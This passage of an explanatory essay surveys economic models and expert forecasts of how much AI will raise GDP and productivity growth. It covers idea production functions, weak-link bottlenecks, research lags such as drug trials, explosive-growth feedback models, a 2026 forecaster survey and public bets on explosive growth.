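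Agrawal and colleagues point out that this standard is demanding, because productivity counts as constant only if a fixed number of scientists can sustain exponential growth. A field could fall short even if each scientist produced more new ideas every year, and they suggest that chipmaking may be such a case. Alston and Pardey criticise the same estimate for ignoring research lags.

### From 0.28 to 0.6 percent

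Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put an idea production function inside a model of the US economy up to 2030. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic. They describe three scenarios and attach no probabilities to them:

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
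| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Stock of ideas compared with no AI | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |
| Yearly growth in the stock of ideas (1.67% without AI) | 1.69% | 1.76% | 2.02% |

Nearly all of the extra GDP comes from AI doing office and professional work more cheaply. Faster research contributes very little, even in the extreme scenario, and the model's equations show why:

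1. AI raises GDP by about 32 percent, or 0.28 in natural logarithms (the "log points" that economists use).
2. Research receives the same share of GDP as it would without AI, so research input also rises by 0.28.
3. In this model's units, 1 − φ is 2.86 and λ is 1. A lasting increase in research raises the stock of ideas by 1 ÷ 2.86, or 0.35, times as much in the long run. That makes 0.35 × 0.28 = 0.098, or about 10 percent.
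4. By 2030, only 0.6 percent has arrived.

The stock of ideas is large compared with what researchers add each year. It normally grows by 1.67 percent a year, so a third more research raises that rate by about half a percentage point at first. Most of the increase in research also comes after 2027. Even if the whole increase came at once and lasted, the stock of ideas would take about 13 years to get halfway to its long-run level.

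In the model, an idea raises productivity as soon as researchers produce it, so none of this delay comes from trials or factories. AI itself, by contrast, spreads gradually. In the extreme scenario, its share of the work it could do rises from 10 percent in mid-2026 to 60 percent by 2030. The closest thing to a construction delay is that capital becomes more expensive when firms want more of it quickly. If the supply of capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, the extreme scenario's GDP gain would fall from 32 to 21 percent.

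Korinek and his co-authors call their estimate of the research effect "likely a lower bound". They leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, so new ideas in their model do not make AI better at further tasks. Including that feedback would raise the estimate, but including the time needed for trials and construction would lower it. With a lag of even five years between research and use, almost none of the 0.6 percent would arrive by 2030.

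The scenarios may also understate how much AI helps science in particular. They link research to GDP, so in effect AI helps a laboratory about as much as it helps the average business. The same equation gives these results for larger permanent increases in research input:

| Research input | Gain in ideas after 10 years, no lag | With a 5-year lag | With a 10-year lag | Long-run gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
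| 32% higher | 4% | 2% | 0 | 10% |
| 3 times as high | 22% | 13% | 0 | 47% |
| 10 times as high | 68% | 45% | 0 | 124% |

Because ideas get harder to find, ten times as much research eventually only a little more than doubles the economy's stock of ideas. But a 68 percent gain within a decade would still add about five percentage points a year to the growth of ideas. The lag, which the published model sets to zero, determines whether any of that gain arrives within the decade.

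### Weak links

Other economists expect slow growth for a different reason. Some tasks are weak links, which limit total output because other tasks can't easily replace them. The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes this argument both on his own and with Christopher Tonetti. He co-authored the Bloom and Korinek papers and is not the Benjamin Jones of earlier sections.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can solve a huge system of equations almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which equations are worth solving.

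How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Below 1, every task is essential. At 0.5, if people and machines stay in the tasks they do now, making tasks worth a share s of output k times as productive multiplies total output by:

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

Amdahl's law applies here too, with output in place of time. Jones finds, in a result Agrawal and colleagues also cite, that if AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which makes up about a third of GDP, output would rise by only 50 percent. If AI did the same for work that makes up 90 percent of GDP, output would rise tenfold, and at 99 percent it would rise a hundredfold. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, and Jones concludes that this delays the large benefits.

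*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than the productivity of people doing similar tasks. Automation helps mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) up to 2023 would have disappeared, even though existing machines kept getting better.

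The estimates are preliminary and depend on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which Jones and Tonetti used to find out which tasks firms automated each year. They call this step "heroic".

They then let automation speed up both production and research, so that new ideas lead to more automation, which leads to more ideas. If AI continues the automation pattern of the private business sector as a whole, annual growth rises to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. At that point the equations no longer describe a possible economy. These figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper. Agrawal and colleagues report that in an earlier version, output was 4 percent above its old trend after 20 years and 19 percent above it after 40.

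Weak-link models may still be too optimistic about when gains arrive, even if they are right about how large the gains will be, because a weak link is not quite the same as a lag. In the basic equations that Jones and Tonetti use, this year's people and machines perform every task and add to this year's output. If a task is scarce, a firm can get more of it by hiring more people. This is a fair description of recruiting patients, where more hospitals and staff help, but not of waiting five years to see whether a drug prevents dementia, which extra staff can't speed up.

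### A research process in four stages

Agrawal and his co-authors look inside research itself. They treat research productivity as the product of four numbers:

productivity = question generation × idea generation × design × testing

In the paper's drug example, the question is how to treat a disease that has no treatment, and the idea is to look for a small molecule that binds to a faulty protein. Design productivity is the chance that a molecule chosen for testing works, and testing productivity is the number of tests each scientist can run in a given time.

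Suppose a chemist can test 100 molecules a year and 1 percent of them work, giving one success. If AI raises the success rate to 10 percent, the same 100 tests produce ten successes. If AI instead proposes ten times as many molecules of the same quality, the chemist can still test only 100 and still finds one that works. In the formula, improving the candidates therefore has a different effect from adding more of them, a difference that also matters a lot in Phase II trials.

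Agrawal and his co-authors stress that a bottleneck at any stage can hold back the whole process. In their formula, though, bottlenecks are less severe than weak links. Halving the number of tests halves research output, but doubling the success rate fully offsets this. With weak links, improving one stage helps less and less if the others don't improve.

The model includes some time for testing. Each test takes one period, and a search takes an average of 1 ÷ (the chance of success) tests, so raising that chance from 1 to 10 percent cuts the average search from 100 tests to 10. But a test only checks whether a molecule binds to a protein, and a positive result is final. The model has no separate stage for human trials, building factories or adoption.

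Oettl, one of the co-authors, partly fills this gap by applying the framework to particular industries. For drugs, he counts clinical trials as the testing stage, which takes more than ten years and costs about $2 billion per drug. He argues that AI has moved the bottleneck from design to testing. In chip design, AI can lay out circuits in hours instead of months, but engineers still have to make the chips and check their reliability. In software, nearly every stage is digital, so AI can go from question to test thousands of times without waiting for anything physical.

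### When research speeds up research

The most optimistic models start from software. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, explains the feedback loop. Once AI can do all AI research, better algorithms let the same chips run more "AI researchers", who find still better algorithms. Whether the loop accelerates depends on whether the added research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If algorithms have historically improved faster than research input has grown, the loop should accelerate.

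Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the loop to many fields. Korinek is a co-author of this paper too. It has two kinds of feedback:

- **Between fields.** Research and automation in one field make research in others more productive. Better chips, for example, make it cheaper to run the AI that designs software, and better software helps engineers design chips.
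- **Through the economy.** Better technology raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research.

Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. A field whose own returns are too weak to sustain a feedback loop can still take part in one, because advances in other fields contribute to its progress. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of other research, and output approaches infinity within six years. Davidson and his co-authors find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

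This explains much of the gap between six years and Jones and Tonetti's date of 2060. Growth can explode in both models, and the timing depends on how quickly AI takes over the tasks that people still do. But the bottlenecks Davidson and colleagues describe in their summary are also tasks, and the summary includes no minimum time for completing a trial or building a factory.

A minimum time would matter a great deal if it fell inside the loop. Suppose that technology takes one year to double, and that each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before. Without any further delay, it would double infinitely often within five years. Now add a fixed physical test to every doubling:

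| Physical test in each doubling | Years for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 |
| Three months | 7 |
| One year | 14.5 |
| Five years | 54.5 |

With a three-month test, progress is still very fast but never becomes infinite. With a five-year test, the first doubling takes six years and the tenth takes just over five years. Under Moore's law, a doubling takes about two years.

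Software research may need hardly any physical tests, so the first or second row could describe it. A loop that depends on new chip factories would look more like the lower rows, because the factories take several years to build. Medicine is mostly outside the loop because AI research does not need new drugs to continue. Drug trials would therefore not stop AI from improving explosively, but patients would still have to wait for the results. Even if Davidson and his co-authors are right about AI, the rise in medical output could still come a decade later.

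### Growth without new science

Epoch AI has also built a full model of the economy, called the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, and describes it in *GATE* (2025). It has three parts:

1. Investment in chips, chip factories, data centres and AI research increases "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms.
2. More effective compute lets AI perform a larger share of the tasks that people do now, and lets more copies of it work on each task.
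3. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into the first step.

An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest, weighing consumption now against consumption later. Users can change the assumptions. For example, they can make investors unsure how much computing power full automation needs, which would probably slow investment.

GATE models construction in more detail than the other models do. It includes adjustment costs, which make both computing and ordinary capital more expensive to expand quickly. For instance, a firm that grows by 10 percent a year might pay a tenth more than the normal price for each new plant, while one that tries to double in a year might pay twice the normal price. The planner therefore spreads construction over several years. The model also includes limits on energy and chip efficiency, and a resource in fixed supply, such as land. Adjustment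 costs don't set a minimum building time, though, because a planner who is willing to pay enough can always build faster.

GATE leaves out all productivity growth from research outside AI, mainly to keep the model simple. It therefore doesn't include drug trials, and a better battery or a cure for a disease would add nothing to economic output in the model. Any acceleration in growth comes from AI doing existing kinds of work on a much larger scale.

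That may be enough for very fast growth. In a review of this literature, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. On this view, GDP could start growing very fast while most AI-designed drugs were still in trials, and the timing would depend on how fast robots and factories could multiply.

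## What forecasters expect over the next decade, and why they differ

Forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers. Forecasters disagree about how much ordinary work AI will take over, how fast firms will adopt it, and whether it will speed up invention. Some of the lowest forecasts and some of the highest leave out new science.

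### Two forecasts from one formula

Acemoglu looks at work that people already do and asks how much cheaper AI will make it. He multiplies four numbers:

TFP gain = share of GDP from tasks AI could affect × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share of the value

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year and got a result about ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs:

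| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |

The first input matters most. Changing it alone from 20 to 60 percent would raise Acemoglu's result to about 2 percent.

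Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent is too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Harder tasks, such as diagnosing a patient's cough, depend on context and have no quick test of success. Allowing for them, he puts the ten-year gain at no more than 0.53 percent for TFP and about 0.9 percent for GDP. The GDP figure is higher because firms also invest more. In his first draft, Acemoglu estimated 0.71 percent instead of 0.66, and some later comparisons still use the earlier figure.

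The formula leaves out new drugs and materials because Acemoglu doesn't expect large scientific advances from AI within the ten years. According to MIT Sloan, the only two developments he names that would considerably change his estimate are AI affecting more tasks and AI becoming better at discoveries such as new materials and drugs.

Even if he is wrong about how soon the discoveries will come, he may be right to leave most of them out, because his ten-year forecast ends in about 2034, before a typical drug that entered human trials in 2026 would win approval. The omission is harder to defend for discoveries that need no trial or factory, such as better algorithms.

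According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), Aghion and Bunel also estimate the gain from existing work, but they think it will probably be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas. The paper cites two other forecasts. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to make US GDP 1.5 percent larger by 2035. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it.

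### What economists and AI experts told a 2026 survey

Karger and colleagues also ran a survey between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast US growth, first based on their own expectations and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

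In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of research in months or even days. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average. The median growth forecasts, in percent a year, were:

| Group | Own expectation, 2025–29 | Rapid progress, 2025–29 | Rapid progress, 2045–49 | Rapid progress, 2045–49: one-in-ten chance of exceeding |
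|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.1 |

The 2.5 percent is an average over the five years to 2030 and is half a percentage point above the typical government or private forecast. Even the economists' forecast of 3.3 percent under rapid progress is close to the US average since 1947, which MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts at about 3 percent.

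Economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to the time AI will take to spread. They compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. Some mentioned construction, and one wrote that "power plants and robots need to be built first". Others expected a productivity J-curve, in which gains appear only after firms have reorganised. One economist expected only a moderate effect on productivity in general but thought faster scientific discovery would be "a game changer".

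These delays explain the forecasts for 2025–29 better than those for 2045–49. By 2045, a drug or battery discovered in 2030 would have had 15 years to reach customers, and firms would have had as long to reorganise. Yet in the rapid scenario, economists expect growth of only 3.5 percent in 2045–49. They must also expect more lasting limits on growth, such as weak links, ideas that get harder to find, or a smaller workforce. In the same scenario, they expect only 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work by 2050, down from 62 percent in early 2026.

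Karger and colleagues then asked whether economists disagree mainly about AI progress or about its economic effects. They pooled the economists' forecasts for 2025–29 and split the total variance, a measure of spread, into three parts. About 84 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about how likely rapid progress is.

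The last figure is so small partly because these economists don't expect rapid progress to change growth much. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Moving from 7 to 20 percent raises the overall forecast by only 0.13 percentage points if rapid progress adds one point to growth, but by 2.6 points if it adds 20. Tom Cunningham, an economist who collects forecasts of AI and growth, concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about AI's future abilities. That could be true of a group that includes people who expect explosive growth, even if it isn't true of this one.

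The survey has other weaknesses. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it. Respondents also saw charts of past growth as they answered, which may have pulled their forecasts towards past rates. Another panel, surveyed in February 2026, thought rapid progress more likely but gave similar growth forecasts.

### Moll and Imas's baseline, and a bet

Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, but they consider annual GDP growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, while stressing that this is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous.

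They accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion once machines replace workers, because a shortage of labour then no longer limits output. For this to happen in practice, they argue, five assumptions must all hold:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI can produce.
3. Customers can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
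4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

The second assumption matters because GDP growth weights each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose output grows by 50 percent a year in automated industries and 2 percent elsewhere. If automated industries receive 10 percent of spending, GDP grows by 6.8 percent a year. If their products become so cheap that their share falls to 4 percent, GDP growth drops to 3.9 percent, even though their output is growing as fast as before.

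Slow science mainly casts doubt on the fifth assumption, but it isn't clear that explosive growth needs that assumption. The GATE model leaves out all research except research on AI, and growth in the model can still be explosive.

Moll has also bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms he and Andrew Ho agreed in August with the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent higher than a year earlier. It has staked $60,000 against the other side's $240,000, so it comes out ahead on average if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent. Imas is not part of the bet.

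A rebound from a recession doesn't count, because the rise must be measured from the previous peak. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 90 and then reached 104 a year later, it would be almost 16 percent above the low point but only 4 percent above the peak. The terms also exclude AI systems from the population count, in case official statistics ever include them.

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll. But the bet tests only the most extreme forecasts. Moll would win even if growth peaked at 14 percent, far above his own baseline. The bet also ends too soon for most new science to affect it. Few drugs or materials discovered since it began could be in wide use by 2033, while a 15 percent rise in US output is worth about $5 trillion a year. If MacAskill's side wins, it will almost certainly be because AI and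 robots took over existing work.

### The case for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas cite several people in the AI industry who expect much faster growth. Amodei has suggested that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the following decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for the economy to double in the 2030s.

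Forecasters who expect rapid growth argue that AI could greatly expand the supply of workers. It takes about two decades to raise and educate a person, but a company can run another copy of an AI system as soon as it has the chips. If AI can do most jobs, the effective workforce can grow as fast as firms can build computers and robots. The extra output then pays for more computers and robots.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world growth in GATE simulations can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. They then added three more conservative assumptions: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent a year once AI had automated 40 percent of tasks.

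That is about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the 20th century. Those countries grew largely by building factories and adopting methods invented elsewhere, so growth of around 10 percent can happen without new science. But they started far behind the richest countries and had many proven methods to copy. The United States would have to use AI to achieve similar growth when it is already among the richest countries.

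Potlogea and Ho don't take the model's dates literally. Its standard version predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. It also puts the optimal investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 50 times the announced size of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Chip factories take years to build, so the industry could hardly have absorbed that much. They accept that the model doesn't explicitly include slow adoption or the robots that manual work requires. They conclude that neither sceptics nor believers in explosive growth have good grounds for certainty.

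Supporters of fast growth expect AI to shorten some of these delays. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises their argument that advanced systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve problems that delay their own adoption. If so, the decades that factories took to reorganise around electric motors would be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread. The argument is more plausible for office work than for a chip plant waiting for a power connection.

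### The forecasts on one scale

Some of these forecasts give a one-time gain in the level of GDP and others an annual growth rate. The table converts them all to annual growth rates, assuming 2 percent annual growth without AI, and shows how large an economy that starts at 100 would be after ten years at each rate.

| Forecast | Original form | Growth a year | GDP after ten years | Role of new science |
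|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | – | 2.0% | 122 | – |
| Acemoglu | Level of US GDP after ten years | 2.1% | 123 | Left out |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | US growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 128 | Up to each respondent |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years | 2.7% | 130 | Left out |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid progress | US growth, 2025–29 | 3.3% | 138 | Part of the scenario |
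| Moll and Imas | Growth in rich countries, next 10–15 years | 4–5% | 148–163 | No explosion expected |
| Amodei | Annual growth, no fixed end year | 10–15% | 259–405 | Central to his essay |
| Potlogea and Ho, cautious version | World growth once AI has automated 40% of tasks | 12% | 311 | Left out, except AI research |
| Aschenbrenner | Annual growth by about 2030 | 30% | 1,379 | Begins with AI research |

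The conversion is rough. Aghion and Bunel's figure leaves out any extra investment, which would raise GDP further. The fastest growth rates would also begin only after some years, so the economy would be smaller in ten years than the table shows. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the world economy, but adds 0.12 percentage points a year for Acemoglu's forecast instead of the 0.09 used for the table.

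The newer scenarios from Korinek and his co-authors, which run to 2030, cover almost the whole range. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* notes that these scenarios exclude advances in robotics, so even the highest omits the automation of physical jobs.

Forecasts that leave out new science can be either low or high. Acemoglu and GATE both omit discoveries in medicine and materials, but Acemoglu predicts almost no change in growth, while GATE can produce explosive growth. They differ mainly in how much existing work AI takes over.

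### Ordinary work or research?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that this will also be true of AI's actual effects. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they dispute a view they attribute to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI will change the economy mainly by speeding up research. They point out that three of the five benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* are advances in research, and that Amodei never clearly argues in it that widespread use of AI will bring fast growth.

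Their first argument is historical. They estimate that research and development accounts for only about 20 percent of recent growth in US labour productivity. The rest comes from more capital per worker, better management and the spread of existing knowledge, among other things.

They also think research jobs are harder to automate than they look. Besides reasoning, scientists run long projects, handle equipment and make sense of images and instruments. An AI that could do all of this could probably do most other jobs too, and those jobs make up far more of the economy.

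A hypothetical calculation shows how much this changes the importance of science lags. If labour productivity grows by 2 percent a year and research contributes a fifth of that, research adds 0.4 percentage points a year. If AI immediately tripled this contribution, output would be about 8 percent higher after ten years, but with a ten-year lag, none of that gain would have arrived by then. If AI instead doubled the effective amount of labour in the economy, and labour receives 60 percent of income, output would rise by about 52 percent (2^0.6 ≈ 1.52) before firms added any other machines or buildings, and drug trials would not delay this gain.

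But the 20 percent figure probably understates research's contribution. Firms buy more computers per worker because researchers made computers better and cheaper, but growth accounting credits much of the resulting gain to capital. Measured research spending also leaves out some of the benefit to other firms and countries.

Faster progress in AI research could also produce systems that take over ordinary work sooner. It can affect the economy much faster than a new drug, because companies can release better software within months.

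If Erdil and Barnett are right, ten-year drug trials would do little to slow total growth. The time firms take to reorganise and to build data centres, power stations and robots would matter more.

Barnett has made a bet of his own with Ted Sanders, with terms given in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins if world output or energy use rises at least 30 percent above its previous yearly peak in a single year before 2043. That threshold is twice as high as the one in Moll's bet, but the deadline is nine years later.
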